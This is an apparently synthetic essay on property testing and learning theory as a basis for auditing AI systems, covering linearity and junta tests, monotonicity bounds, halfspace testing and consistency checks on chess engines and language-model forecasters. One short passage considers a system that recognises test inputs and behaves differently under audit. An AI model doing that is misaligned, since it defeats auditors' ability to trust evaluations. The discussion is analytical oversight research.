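# Whether an auditor must understand what it checks: testing theory and AI oversight

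## What testing, learning and understanding mean here

Property testing is a branch of theoretical computer science that studies objects too large to inspect in full, such as a graph with billions of edges or a program with more possible inputs than anyone could try. Its researchers work out how few questions about such an object are enough to tell whether it has some property or is far from having it. Computational learning theory, a neighbouring field, studies the more ambitious task of reconstructing the object, or something very close to it, from the answers. Together the two fields make precise a question that arises whenever somebody has to approve an AI system: can an auditor certify a system that the auditor could neither rebuild nor explain?

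Saying that an auditor "understands" a system can mean that the auditor can reconstruct what it does, by predicting its output on nearly every input, or that the auditor can explain the mechanism that produces those outputs. An engineer who trains a second neural network to copy the outputs of a first one has reconstructed the first network's behaviour, but may still not know how either network works. Conversely, a locksmith can explain how a combination lock works without knowing the combination that opens a particular lock.

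The theorems of property testing bear directly only on reconstruction. In them, the tester and the learner both see only inputs and outputs, so a proof that checking takes less work than learning shows that an auditor can do without a reconstruction. The theorems leave open whether an explanation of the mechanism would reduce the work of checking or make it safer.

### The object, the questions and the distance

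In the theory, the thing under audit is a function f, a rule that assigns one output to each input. Suppose a lender has a program that reads a form with 100 yes-or-no questions and then approves or declines the applicant. There are 2^100 possible forms, about 10^30, so nobody will ever see the whole table of decisions. (A program that decides partly at random fits the picture too, if the random draw counts as part of the input.)

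A property is a set of functions, and f has the property if it belongs to the set. Say the lender claims that the program only applies a checklist, approving an applicant exactly when certain answers are yes and certain others are no, and ignoring the rest of the form. Logicians call such a rule a conjunction. The property is then the set of all conjunctions over 100 variables, and the auditor has to find out whether the program is one of them, but not which one.

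The auditor may have query access or sample access. With query access, it makes up forms and submits them, so it can change a single answer and submit the form again. With sample access, it gets randomly chosen applications together with the decisions on them. How much choosing the inputs helps depends on the property, and the difference can be very large. One example is linearity. A linear function's output depends only on whether the number of yes answers among some fixed set of questions is odd or even. According to *On Active and Passive Testing* (Alon, Hod and Weinstein, 2018), testing whether a function is linear takes a constant number of queries, however long the form. With sample access, it takes slightly more than n random samples for a form with n questions, which is also how many samples it takes to learn the function.

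The distance between two functions is the share of inputs on which they differ. Two versions of the lender's program that disagree on 3 forms in 100 are at distance 0.03. The distance from a function to a property is its distance to the nearest function that has the property, and the function is ε-far from the property if that distance is at least ε.

A share of inputs depends on how much each input counts. Ron (2008), in *Property Testing*, uses "standard testing" for the case where every possible input counts equally and the auditor has query access. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron (1998), in *Property Testing and Its Connection to Learning and Approximation*, allow any probability distribution over inputs, so forms that applicants often submit can count more than forms nobody fills in. A test is distribution-free if its guarantee holds for any unknown distribution of inputs.

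With these terms in place, a tester for a property is an algorithm that takes a distance ε and access to an unknown function f, and that meets two conditions:

- if f has the property, the algorithm accepts with probability at least 2/3;
- if f is ε-far from the property, the algorithm rejects with probability at least 2/3.

The figure 2/3 is arbitrary. An auditor who wants an error probability of δ can repeat the test and take the majority result, and the number of repetitions grows only with log(1/δ). The gap between the two conditions matters far more. With ε = 0.1, a program that matches some checklist on 95% of forms is neither a conjunction nor 0.1-far from one, so the tester may either accept or reject it. Without this gap, testing would be infeasible for most properties, because a tester can't distinguish a function that breaks the rule on a single input out of 10^30 from one that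 never breaks it unless it happens to try that input.

Testers also differ in the mistakes they can make. Suppose the property is "approves everyone who answers yes to question 1". An auditor can collect forms with a yes there and reject the program if it declines any of them. This tester has one-sided error, which means it never rejects a program that has the property. Anyone can check a rejection by looking at the declined form. Now suppose the property is "approves at least half of all possible forms". The auditor has to estimate the approval rate from a sample, and an unlucky sample can lead it to reject a program that has the property or accept one that doesn't. This tester has two-sided error.

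Real systems seldom fit a specification exactly. Goldreich and colleagues list a variant of testing that allows for this, in which the tester must accept everything within distance ε₁ of the property and reject everything further away than ε₂. This requirement is often harder to meet.

### Learning, and the question of 1998

The standard model of learning is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner receives random inputs with their outputs under a function f and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, produce a hypothesis h that agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of inputs. "Probably" refers to δ and "approximately" to ε. The learner is promised that f belongs to a known class of functions. If that promise is false, there is no guarantee about what the learner will produce.

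A proper learner must return a hypothesis from that same class. For the lender's program, a proper learner returns a checklist, while an improper learner may return any software that predicts the decisions well.

The number of samples needed for learning depends on how flexible the class is, which is usually measured by its VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. This is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs. Rules of the form "approve if income exceeds t" have VC dimension 1. For any one applicant, some threshold approves and another declines, but no threshold approves the poorer of two applicants and declines the richer. Producing every pattern on d inputs takes 2^d different functions, so the class of conjunctions over 100 variables, which has about 3^100 members, cannot have a VC dimension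 above 158. For a fixed ε, the number of samples that distribution-free learning needs is proportional to the VC dimension.

No single number plays this role for testing, and the search for one goes back to two papers from 1998. Ronitt Rubinfeld and Madhu Sudan had already defined testing for checking programs, using queries and counting all inputs equally. Goldreich and colleagues broadened the definition to parallel PAC learning, then compared the two. They partly wanted to avoid unnecessary work, since learning a whole function may be "over-kill", in their word, for somebody who only wants to know whether it has a property. They also wanted to help learners, which rely on the promise that f belongs to the class and may benefit from testing that promise before putting effort into learning.

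*Testing Problems with Sub-Learning Sample Complexity* (Kearns and Ron, 1998) considers a similar use. Before training a model, an engineer with little data might want to know whether a small decision tree could fit the problem or whether the problem calls for a neural network, which is slower to train and needs more data. A tester only has to establish that a good approximation exists, without constructing one as a learner must.

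In *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* (2020), Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms credit both papers with raising the question of which classes of functions can be tested more efficiently than they can be learned, which they treat as central to the field.

It isn't obvious whether testing should take fewer examples than learning, because two differences between the tasks have opposite effects. The tester has the advantage of returning only one bit, while the learner must return a whole function. But the learner is promised that the function belongs to the class, while the tester has to cope with every function that is far from the class, including functions built to look as if they belonged. Kearns and Ron showed that decision trees with s leaves can be tested from roughly √s random examples, whereas learning them takes on the order of s. This comparison assumes a fixed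 number of input dimensions and uniform inputs, and the tester is guaranteed to reject only functions far from somewhat larger trees. For some other classes, testing saves almost no examples.

### Why learning puts an upper limit on the cost of testing

One direction of the comparison is settled, at least for proper learning. An auditor that can properly learn a class can also test for it with hardly any extra questions. Goldreich and colleagues gave the following argument, and Ron later worked out explicit constants for it.

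The auditor runs the proper learner on f as though the promise held, with the learner's accuracy set to ε/2. If the learner returns nothing, returns something outside the class, or runs past its budget, the auditor rejects. Otherwise, the learner has returned a hypothesis h in the class. The auditor then draws about 72/ε fresh random inputs and accepts if h and f disagree on at most a 3ε/4 fraction of them.

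If f has the property, then the promise was true and h is probably within ε/2 of f, so the observed rate of disagreement will most likely stay under 3ε/4. If f is ε-far from the property, then every member of the class, including h, disagrees with f on at least a share ε of inputs. The observed rate on fresh inputs will then most likely exceed 3ε/4, however well h fitted the examples the learner saw. The threshold is halfway between ε/2 and ε, and the second sample only has to be large enough to tell those two rates apart, so its size depends on ε alone.

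The learner has to be proper for this to work. An improper learner could return some h outside the class that closely matches f. The second step would then find little disagreement, and the auditor would accept even if f were far from everything in the class. For example, if the lender's program were a complicated set of exceptions, an improper learner could copy it accurately, and the auditor would accept it even if no checklist came close to matching it.

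So testing takes at most as many questions as proper learning to accuracy ε/2, plus a number proportional to 1/ε. The added term is needed because a class with a single member takes no questions to learn, since the learner can name the member without looking at any data, but an auditor still needs about 1/ε questions to check that the system in front of them is that member. Blais and colleagues set such classes aside as pathological. Similarly, the tester needs at most the proper learner's running time plus the time to evaluate h on the extra inputs. Improper learners give no such limit on time. Assuming a standard conjecture of complexity theory, Goldreich and colleagues show that there are classes that an improper learner can learn efficiently but no tester can test efficiently, if the tester sees only random samples and must work for any distribution.

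The lender's program illustrates the limit in practice. Each of the 100 questions can enter a checklist as "must be yes", as "must be no" or not at all, which gives 3^100 possible conjunctions. Mohri's *Learning with Finite Hypothesis Sets* describes a simple proper learner that starts with a checklist requiring both yes and no for every question, then removes each requirement that an approved form violates. If the program is a conjunction, the remaining checklist agrees with every decision in the sample.

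To see how many forms it needs, take any one checklist that is wrong on more than a share ε of forms. It agrees with m random decisions with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is less than e^(−εm). There are at most |H| wrong checklists, where |H| is the size of the class, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H|·e^(−εm). Setting this equal to δ and solving for m gives

m = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

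For an error of 0.05 and a confidence of 95%, that is (ln 3^100 + ln 20)/0.05, or (109.9 + 3.0)/0.05, roughly 2,260 forms. The class has about 5 × 10^47 members, but the sample size depends on the logarithm of that number, so it grows only in proportion to the number of questions on the form. Mohri's example, with 10 variables, an error of 0.1 and a confidence of 98%, gives a sample size of 149.

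Learning to an error of 0.05 is enough for a test at ε = 0.1. The second step takes another 720 forms with Ron's constant, so the whole audit uses about 2,980 forms out of 10^30. With these numbers, the same bounds give an error probability of roughly one in ten in either direction.

Auditing by reconstructing the checklist takes little work, but the auditor ends up holding the checklist, so the method doesn't help anyone who could not have reconstructed it. The cases that matter for the opening question are those where a tester needs far fewer queries than reconstruction does. Conjunctions are one such case. Ron reports a tester for them that can make queries and assumes uniform inputs, and the number of queries it needs depends on ε but does not grow with the length of the form.

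### What the definitions take for granted

The definitions contain three assumptions that hold comfortably for the lender's checklist and come under strain when the object is an AI system.

Testing requires the property to be defined exactly, as a set of functions, so that every possible function is either in the set or outside it. "Is a conjunction" defines such a set, but "is honest" does so only if somebody first settles, for each input, which outputs count as honest. "ε-far" refers to a function's distance from the nearest member of the set, so it has no meaning until the set is defined.

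The distance is an average over inputs, so a tester can accept a design that is wrong on a small fraction of them. Goldreich and colleagues defend this tolerance with the example of an engineer who must accept or reject a design and can modify it later, at a cost proportional to the number of changes. The tester rejects designs that would be expensive to repair, and though it may accept a flawed design, a few changes would fix it. This defence is good where harm grows with the number of faults, but much weaker where one fault can do most of the harm. A program that behaves disastrously on one input in ten million is at distance 0.0000001 from a program that never does, so a tester with ε = 0.1 can pass it and still meet its own standard.

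The object must not react to the test. The definitions fix f before the first question, and f stays the same whoever is asking and whatever they asked before. A system that carries information over from one question to the next, or that its developer retrains between the audit and the release, is not one fixed f. A system that recognises a test from the wording of the input may still be a single function mathematically, but then the auditor's inputs differ recognisably from the ones the system will receive in use, and the guarantee holds for the distribution of test inputs rather than the one that matters.

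## How a few local checks can certify a global property

The tester for checklists that Ron reports needs no more queries for a long form than for a short one. It belongs to a family of similar testers, each of which picks inputs at random and checks whether the function obeys a small rule that involves only a few inputs at a time. This works if a function has the property exactly when it never breaks the rule, and if a function far from having the property breaks the rule often. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) makes the second point by saying that testers work well where "local violations" are ubiquitous.

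The second condition can fail even when the first holds. A list of a million numbers is in ascending order exactly when every neighbouring pair is. But if the list is half a million ones followed by half a million zeros, only one neighbouring pair is out of order, even though half the entries would have to change to put the list in order. An auditor that compares random neighbours will almost certainly miss that pair, whereas comparing two random entries from anywhere in the list would expose the problem about half the time. So the choice of rule matters, and for some properties no rule works as well as one would like.

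### The linearity test

Linearity, the odd-or-even rule on a fixed set of questions, is the best-known case where both conditions hold. Yes counts as 1 and no as 0, and two forms x and y are added question by question, with 1 + 1 = 0, so x + y has a yes wherever exactly one of them does. A function f whose outputs are also 0 or 1 is linear exactly when f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for every pair of forms.

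In 1993, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld turned this equation into a test. The auditor picks x and y at random, submits x, y and x + y, and checks whether the three answers satisfy the equation. A linear function passes every time. It is harder to show that a function that passes most of the time must be close to a single linear function. The proof has to rule out a function that follows one linear function on some forms and a different one elsewhere, yet still satisfies the equation most of the time.

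O'Donnell (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, gives a short proof that this can't happen. For each set S of questions, let c_S be the share of forms on which f agrees with the parity of S, minus the share on which it disagrees. If f is at distance d_S from that parity, then c_S = 1 − 2d_S. The squares of all these numbers add up to 1, and the probability that f passes one check comes out as

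1/2 + 1/2 · Σ c_S³.

Because the squares of the coefficients c_S sum to 1, their cubes sum to at most the largest c_S. This largest coefficient corresponds to the linear function nearest to f and equals 1 − 2d, where d is the distance between the two functions. So f passes a check with probability at most 1 − d, and a function that is ε-far from linear fails each check with probability at least ε.

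Suppose the form has 1,000 questions and the auditor wants to catch any function that is 0.05-far from linear. A single check misses such a function with probability at most 0.95, and 59 independent checks all miss it with probability at most 0.95^59, about 0.048. So 59 checks, or 177 queries, give 95% confidence. To learn the function, the auditor would submit 1,000 forms, each with a single yes, and note which ones produce a 1. Substantially fewer queries would not be enough, because there are 2^1000 linear functions, any two of them disagree on half of all forms, and each query yields one bit. With a million questions, learning the function would take a million queries, while the test would still take 177.

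The auditor does need to choose the inputs. If it draws forms with 1,000 questions at random, then for any feasible number of forms, hardly any subset smaller than several hundred will add up to another form in the sample. The auditor therefore has nothing to check until the sample is nearly large enough to learn from. This fits Alon, Hod and Weinstein's result that a linearity tester given random samples has almost no advantage over a learner.

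### From most inputs to each input

A program that passes may still be wrong on up to 5% of forms, including the one somebody cares about. For linear functions, the auditor can get around this with a method called self-correction. Let g be the linear function nearest to f. To find g(x) for a form x, the auditor picks a random form y and adds f(y) to f(x + y). Since y is random, x + y is random too, so each answer is wrong with probability at most ε. With probability at least 1 − 2ε, both answers are right, and their sum is g(y) + g(x + y), which equals g(x).

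The method works even if the program always gets x wrong, because the auditor asks about other forms instead. With ε = 0.05, one attempt is right at least 90% of the time. Taking the majority answer from eleven attempts requires 22 queries and gives a wrong result with probability at most about 0.0003. The test bounds the share of forms on which the program is wrong, which for most properties leaves room for rare failures. Self-correction bounds the probability of error on each form separately. The only randomness is in the auditor's choices, so the bound holds whether the program's errors are accidental or planted.

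The same trick works in ordinary arithmetic. *Distribution-Free Testing of Linear Functions on R^n* (2019) notes that the linearity test extends to functions between any two finite groups (sets with a suitable form of addition), with a number of queries proportional to 1/ε. Multiplying by a fixed constant modulo a prime is one such function. Suppose a chip gets this multiplication wrong on 1% of inputs. To find the product for x, a user can pick a random r, have the chip multiply x + r and r separately by the constant, and subtract the second result from the first. For every x, the answer is right at least 98% of the time, even if the chip always gets x itself wrong.

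Self-correction works for linear functions because the values at y and x + y determine the value at x, and each of those two inputs looks random on its own. If a property leaves the outputs on different inputs unrelated, querying other inputs gives no information about the value at x.

### An extreme gap between testing and learning

Linear functions are fairly easy to learn anyway, since most auditors could make 1,000 queries. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Ron gave an example, repeated by Blais and colleagues, of a class of functions that is infeasible to learn. Functions in this class must output 1 whenever the first bit of the input is 1, and may output anything otherwise. The lender's rule of approving everyone who answers yes to question 1 is one such property.

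With 100 questions, 2^99 possible forms have a no to question 1, and functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of decisions on them. The VC dimension is therefore 2^99, about 6 × 10^29, and learning from samples takes a number of examples proportional to that. Testing takes far fewer. The smallest change that gives a program the property is to reverse its decision on every form that has a yes to question 1 and gets declined. The distance to the property is exactly the share of such forms, so if a program is ε-far, each random sample reveals a violation with probability at least ε. For ε = 0.05, 59 samples again give 95% confidence, this time without any queries and whatever distribution the forms come from.

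The test takes little work because the auditor can ignore everything the program does on the other half of the forms. Some requirements for AI systems can be tested in the same way. A hospital might require its chatbot to refer a patient to a nurse whenever the patient mentions chest pain. If a person can tell from a single exchange whether the chatbot complied, the work needed to estimate how often it breaks the rule doesn't depend on how complicated the chatbot is. But the auditor learns nothing about the rest of the chatbot's behaviour, and self-correction can't help with that, because the rule doesn't connect one answer with another.

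Blais and colleagues concede that nobody would study this class for its own sake. They looked for natural classes with a similar advantage and found two, juntas and monotone functions. For both, the number of random samples a tester needs is at most the VC dimension raised to some power below 1, even when the distribution is unknown. An auditor who can also choose the inputs does far better.

### Juntas: testing without naming the variables

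A k-junta is a function that depends on at most k of its variables. For example, a lender might claim that its program uses only five of the 100 answers, without disclosing which five.

*Efficiently Testing Sparse GF(2) Polynomials* (Diakonikolas, Lee and colleagues, 2008) describes the basic check, which takes two queries, as a building block of its tester. The auditor picks a group of questions, fills in the rest of the form at random, and then completes the group twice with independent random answers. If the two decisions differ, at least one question in the group matters. So the auditor can divide the questions at random into enough groups that five relevant ones would probably land in separate groups, and count the groups that affect the decision. If more than five groups do, the lender's claim is false. The number of groups depends on k, not on the length of the form.

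The auditor never learns which variables matter. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that identifying even one relevant variable takes on the order of log n queries, so a tester whose query count doesn't depend on n can't identify any of them. *Classes Testable with O(1/ε) Queries for ε Below an n-Independent Threshold* (Bshouty and Haddad, 2026) gives the earlier bound for juntas as k log k + k/ε queries, up to a constant factor, and adds a tester that uses k2^k + 1/ε queries, which is fewer when ε is very small.

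Often the claim under test is more specific than "few variables". The lender may say that the program follows some short formula, which the auditor can check with a technique called "testing by implicit learning". The auditor first finds the groups of questions that matter. Then, for random forms, it works out the answer to the relevant question in each of those groups without knowing which question that is. This yields labelled examples over a handful of unnamed variables. The auditor runs a proper learner on the examples and accepts if some formula of the claimed kind fits. It might end up with the rule "A and B, or C without D" without knowing which questions the letters stand for. It then has the logical form of the rule, but can't use it to predict the decision on a new applicant without querying the program again.

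Bshouty and Haddad use self-correction for the second step. Given a form on which flipping every answer in one group changes the decision, they construct a function that nearly always equals the answer to the group's relevant question. The answer to a single question, such as question 37, is a linear function (the parity of one answer), so self-correction recovers it on any form with a constant number of queries.

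Implicit learning also works for functions of many variables if they are close to functions of few. Diakonikolas and colleagues test whether a function is the parity of at most s conjunctions. A conjunction of 30 answers is true on about one random form in a billion, so dropping the long conjunctions hardly changes the function, and the short ones together contain few variables. The original 2007 version already needed only a number of queries polynomial in s and 1/ε, but it tried every candidate formula and took time exponential in s. The 2008 paper replaced this search with an efficient learning algorithm, which made the running time polynomial too (apart from the time it takes to write out a form).

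### Monotonicity: cheaper than learning, but not constant

A function is monotone if changing an answer from no to yes never turns an approval into a refusal. For a form with 100 questions, learning monotone functions from random samples under an unknown distribution is infeasible. There are about 10^29 ways to fill in the form with exactly 50 yes answers, and adding yes answers to one of them never produces another, so a monotone function can approve or refuse each one independently of the rest.

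Testing takes far fewer queries, but the number still grows with the length of the form. If every form counts equally, the best known tester uses about √n queries for n questions, ignoring logarithmic factors. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^{1/2} queries* that this is nearly the best possible. For any constant c > 0, a tester needs on the order of n^(1/2−c) queries for small enough ε, even if it chooses each query based on the earlier answers. The previous lower bound was about n^(1/3).

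Their proof builds on a 2016 construction that divides a large part of the possible forms into a huge number of regions. Every form in a region must have a yes to that region's set of about √n randomly chosen questions, and the outcome then depends on a single secret question. In one version of the function, a yes to the secret question means approval and the function is monotone, while in the other it means refusal and the function is far from monotone. To tell the versions apart, the auditor needs two forms from the same region that differ on its secret question. But changing many more than √n answers on a form almost always moves it out of the region (or leaves it with so many or so few yes answers that the construction ignores it). Each query therefore seems to check only about √n of the n questions as candidates for the secret one, so about √n queries seem necessary.

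That argument isn't quite right, because a cleverer strategy distinguishes the two versions of this simple construction with about n^(1/4) queries. Chen and colleagues prevent this by nesting regions over many levels. A function far from monotone breaks the rule in many places, but the auditor has to check both forms of an offending pair and may have little guidance on where to find the second.

### Using a tester to repair a model

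In practice, people often want a model to be monotone in only one variable, which is a weaker requirement. For example, a model that predicts the survival of cancer patients should not predict better survival at a later stage of the disease. *Aligning Model Properties via Conformal Risk Control* (Overman, Vallon and Bayati, 2024) starts from requirements like this. It defines an aligned model as one that has a chosen property, and uses a tester to adjust a finished model that the user can't retrain.

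The adjustment replaces each prediction with an interval around it. To check monotonicity, the tester draws a case from the data and a second value for the variable in question, then compares the model's outputs at the two values. It rejects only if the two intervals don't overlap and are in the wrong order. Wider intervals lead to fewer rejections, so the procedure widens them until the rejection rate on a set of calibration data is low enough to keep the expected rate on a new case at or below a chosen level α.

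A function is ε-far if every monotone function falls outside the intervals on more than a fraction ε of inputs. Suppose a single check rejects any ε-far function with probability at least ρ(ε). If the adjusted model is ε-far with probability p, the overall rejection rate is at least p · ρ(ε). That rate is at most α, so p is at most α/ρ(ε), which is the guarantee. For example, if a check rejects ε-far functions one time in five and α is 0.01, the adjusted model is ε-far with probability at most 5%.

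Overman and colleagues tried this on 9,568 records from a power plant, where engineers expect the prediction to fall as exhaust vacuum rises. The original model failed 75% of the checks. With α = 0.05, the procedure widened each prediction into an interval extending about 1.1 above it and 1.6 below, and the failure rate on test data fell to 5%. When they turned the intervals back into single predictions, the mean squared error was 11.4, up from 10.2 for the original model. A model trained to be monotone from the start had an error of 16.2, though they call their method's advantage over it fortuitous.

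The theorem guarantees only that a nearly monotone function probably fits inside the intervals. Any model with wide enough intervals would meet that standard, so a user also has to check their width. Still, the user doesn't need to know how the model works, only to have an exact property and a check that detects departures from it.

### Consistency checks on models stronger than their judges

In the power plant, the auditor could have compared the predictions with measurements. Sometimes no such comparison is possible, because the model is better at the task than any available judge or because the answer depends on future events. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposes looking for contradictions between a model's answers instead. It uses rules of the form "if these inputs are related in this way, the true answers must be related in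 that way". When a model's answers break a rule, at least one is wrong, although the auditor may not know which.

Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays far better than any human, for inconsistencies in how it rates positions. Its ratings run from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). In a position without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board makes no difference to the game, so the rating shouldn't change. In 200,000 randomly generated positions of this kind, the rating changed by more than 0.05 in 20.2% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%. A second check compared the ratings before and after the program's own recommended move in 400,000 positions from real games. The two ratings differed by more than 0.5 in 0.03% of cases. In one position from a master-level game, the recommended move was a blunder that cut the program's estimate of its winning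 chances from 68% to 0%.

A beginner can see that something has gone wrong here without knowing the right rating. But serious contradictions were rare. If 0.09% of positions produce one, 59 random checks will find none about 95% of the time. Fluri and colleagues also searched with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly modifies the positions that produced the largest discrepancies, and found up to nine times as many of the worst failures as with random sampling. Giving Leela eight times as much search per position reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6.

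They also tested monotonicity by asking GPT-3.5-turbo for bail decisions on 1,560 suspects, then altering each suspect's record in ten ways that made it plainly better or plainly worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail on the original record and granted it on a worse one.

For forecasts, the rules come from probability theory. The probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 1, two wordings of the same question must get the same answer, and conditional probabilities must satisfy Bayes' rule. A forecast of the 100-metre world record can't get slower in later years. Fluri and colleagues measured violations of each rule on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. The last column of the table gives GPT-4's results when prompted to work out the opposite question first and answer both together.

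| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations | GPT-4 with the opposite question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event and its negation | 52.6% | 10.9% | 2.9% |
| Two wordings of one question | 30.8% | 12.5% | 17.3% |
| Change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% | not run |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% | 68.6% |

GPT-4 did better than its predecessor on every rule, but only slightly better on Bayes' rule. The special prompt nearly eliminated strong violations of the negation rule but did not help with the other two rules. Strong violations of those two appeared to increase, but only by about five items each, too few to mean much. In a check on the rewording rule, random variation in the models' answers accounted for less than a fifth of the strong violations.

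Both models are now old, but newer systems have the same problem. According to *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), forecasting systems based on language models still commonly break elementary rules of probability, because they usually answer each question separately. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern for forecasts of stock returns. Questions with richer logical connections produced more incoherence, even in models that did better on simpler tasks. Training also has uneven effects. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), reinforcement learning on forecasting reduced one measure of a small model's violations by 75% for the rule on "A and B", but increased it by 46% for the negation rule.

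### What a pass establishes

A failed consistency check proves there is an error, even if the auditor doesn't know the right answer. A pass is much weaker evidence. A theorem guarantees that any function far from linear will often fail the linearity test. No similar theorem can guarantee that a forecaster far from the truth will often contradict itself, because a forecaster could take all its probabilities from a single invented future. Those probabilities would agree perfectly with one another and could all be wrong.

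A forecaster with no view of the future can still do well on consistency checks. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, drew up ten checks and noted that answering 50% to every question passes several of them. Working through the ten conditions shows that it passes seven. One of the three it fails requires the probability of A, multiplied by the probability of B given A, to equal the probability of both, but 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5.

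That rule was also the most informative. Paleka and colleagues compared how badly forecasters violated each check with how accurate they were on questions whose outcomes were known. For this rule, the correlation between inconsistency and forecasting error was 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions generated from news articles. For the negation rule, it was 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, so on the news questions the forecasters that violated it more were, if anything, slightly more accurate. Averaged over all ten checks, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.49. Paleka and colleagues caution that they tested few forecasters and that stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which could explain part of the correlation.

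They then tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent. Their program asked a model several related questions and adjusted the answers until they agreed. This resembles self-correction. It reduced violations of the rules they adjusted for, but it didn't reliably reduce violations of other rules or improve accuracy. A likely reason is that the errors weren't independent of the question. In the linearity test, the auditor replaces a query at x with queries at random inputs, where the program is mostly right. But a model that misjudges an election will probably also misjudge it when the question is reworded, and reconciling two wrong answers produces another wrong answer. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, however, reports gains in both consistency and accuracy from a method that also collects the model's reasoning on a cluster of related questions.

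The linearity test doesn't establish truth either. A program that computes the parity of the wrong questions passes every time, and self-correction will then reliably return the wrong parity. But two different linear functions disagree on half of all forms, so ten random forms with known correct answers would expose the wrong one with probability above 99.9%. Known answers give no such guarantee for coherent forecasters, because two of them can agree on every question settled so far and disagree about all the rest.

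## Properties that cost as much to test as to learn

Some claims about a program sound as simple as linearity, but checking them from random samples takes as much data as reconstructing the program. Suppose the lender says its program is a scorecard, meaning that each answer on the form adds or subtracts a fixed number of points and the program approves an applicant whose total reaches a threshold. Mathematicians call such a rule a halfspace because it divides the space of possible inputs in two along a flat boundary. The auditor wants to know only whether the program is a scorecard, not how many points each answer earns.

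A result from August 2026 settles how many random applications this takes when nobody has told the auditor what distribution they come from. Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Free Halfspace Testing with Samples*, proved that for a form with n questions, a distance ε and an error probability δ, the number is proportional to

(n + log(1/δ)) / ε.

Learning the scorecard takes the same number of applications as checking the lender's claim, up to a constant factor. An auditor who has enough data to check the claim could therefore use the same data to work out a close copy of the scorecard.

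### Why a scorecard can fit coin tosses

The simplest tester collects decisions and accepts if some scorecard matches all of them. It never rejects a genuine scorecard, and with random samples it is the only tester with this guarantee.

A scorecard for 100 questions has 101 adjustable numbers, which are the points for each answer and the threshold. To fit a set of decisions, the auditor can require the total to be 1 above the threshold on every approved form and 1 below it on every declined form, so each form gives one linear equation. With at most 101 forms, none redundant given the others, the equations have a solution whatever the decisions were. Even if the program had tossed a coin for each applicant, some scorecard would fit all of the first 101 decisions, and this tester would have to accept.

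An auditor that tolerates errors in both directions can reject on strong evidence without proof, and for some properties this lets it use fewer samples. Suppose the lender claims that its program approves at most k of the possible forms. Learning such a function takes on the order of k samples, and so does testing it with one-sided error. A tester with two-sided error needs only about k/log k, because it can estimate how many distinct items a source contains from how often the same ones recur. Chen and colleagues prove that no similar reduction is possible for halfspaces, which an earlier lower bound of about n/log n had not ruled out.

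### The lock and key

The proof, which an AI model helped to find, compares two lenders whose samples look alike. Each form has n yes-or-no answers, counted as +1 and −1, followed by a reference number of about 10 log n binary digits. Each lender has a secret key of n numbers chosen at random between 0 and n³.

Each lender produces an application by drawing the ordinary answers at random and tossing a coin for the decision, with +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. It then multiplies each answer by the matching number in the key, adds the results and rounds the sum down. The reference number is this rounded sum plus either 1 or −1, and the two lenders differ only in how they choose between 1 and −1.

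The honest lender adds the decision itself to the sum. Anyone with the key can recompute the sum and subtract it from the reference number. The result is the decision, shifted by a rounding error smaller than 1, so its sign shows whether the program approved. This calculation is a scorecard in which the points for the ordinary answers come from the key and the points for the reference number's digits are powers of two.

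The dishonest lender adds the result of a separate coin toss, so the reference number has nothing to do with the decision. Its decisions are random, and no scorecard predicts them better than chance. (To make the program a fixed function, the lender can toss the decision coin for every possible form in advance. Hardly any form turns up twice in the sample, so the auditor won't notice.)

A form with three answers shows why the auditor can't tell the lenders apart. Suppose the answers are yes, no and yes, and the honest lender's key is (2.3, 5.1, 1.4). The sum is 2.3 − 5.1 + 1.4 = −1.4, which rounds down to −2. If the program approves, the reference number is −2 + 1 = −1. Now suppose the dishonest lender's key is (3.3, 4.1, 1.4). Its sum is 0.6, which rounds down to 0, and if its separate coin gives −1, the reference number is 0 − 1 = −1. The auditor sees the same answers, reference number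 and approval in both cases.

With more forms, the dishonest lender's key has to reproduce every reference number in the sample. Each form adds one equation, and the key contains n unknowns. If the sample is much smaller than n, a solution almost always exists, whatever the results of the coin flips. The new key differs from the old one by only a small amount in each position, while the values range up to n³, so the two keys were almost equally likely to begin with. The two lenders therefore produce any given sample with almost the same probability, and no amount of computation can tell them apart. Once the sample is larger than n, there are more equations than unknowns, and usually no second key fits.

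The factor of 1/ε comes from diluting the sample. If a single uninformative form makes up a share 1 − ε of all applications, the auditor has to wait 1/ε times as long for each informative form.

### Lower VC dimension

The argument about fitting coin tosses applies to many other classes. Blais and colleagues gave a general version in 2020 using a variant of the VC dimension called the lower VC dimension. The ordinary VC dimension is large if the class can produce every pattern of outputs on just one large set of inputs. The lower VC dimension of a class on a collection S of inputs is the largest k such that the class can produce every pattern on every k-member subset of S.

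An auditor who has seen at most k inputs from S has seen nothing that contradicts the claim, whichever inputs they were and whatever the outputs. For halfspaces, the lower VC dimension depends on the choice of S. If S contains three points on a line, no halfspace can accept the outer two and reject the middle one, so the lower VC dimension is at most 2. But if the points of S are in general position, which rules out such alignments, halfspaces over n variables can produce every pattern on any n + 1 of them, and the lower VC dimension equals the ordinary one.

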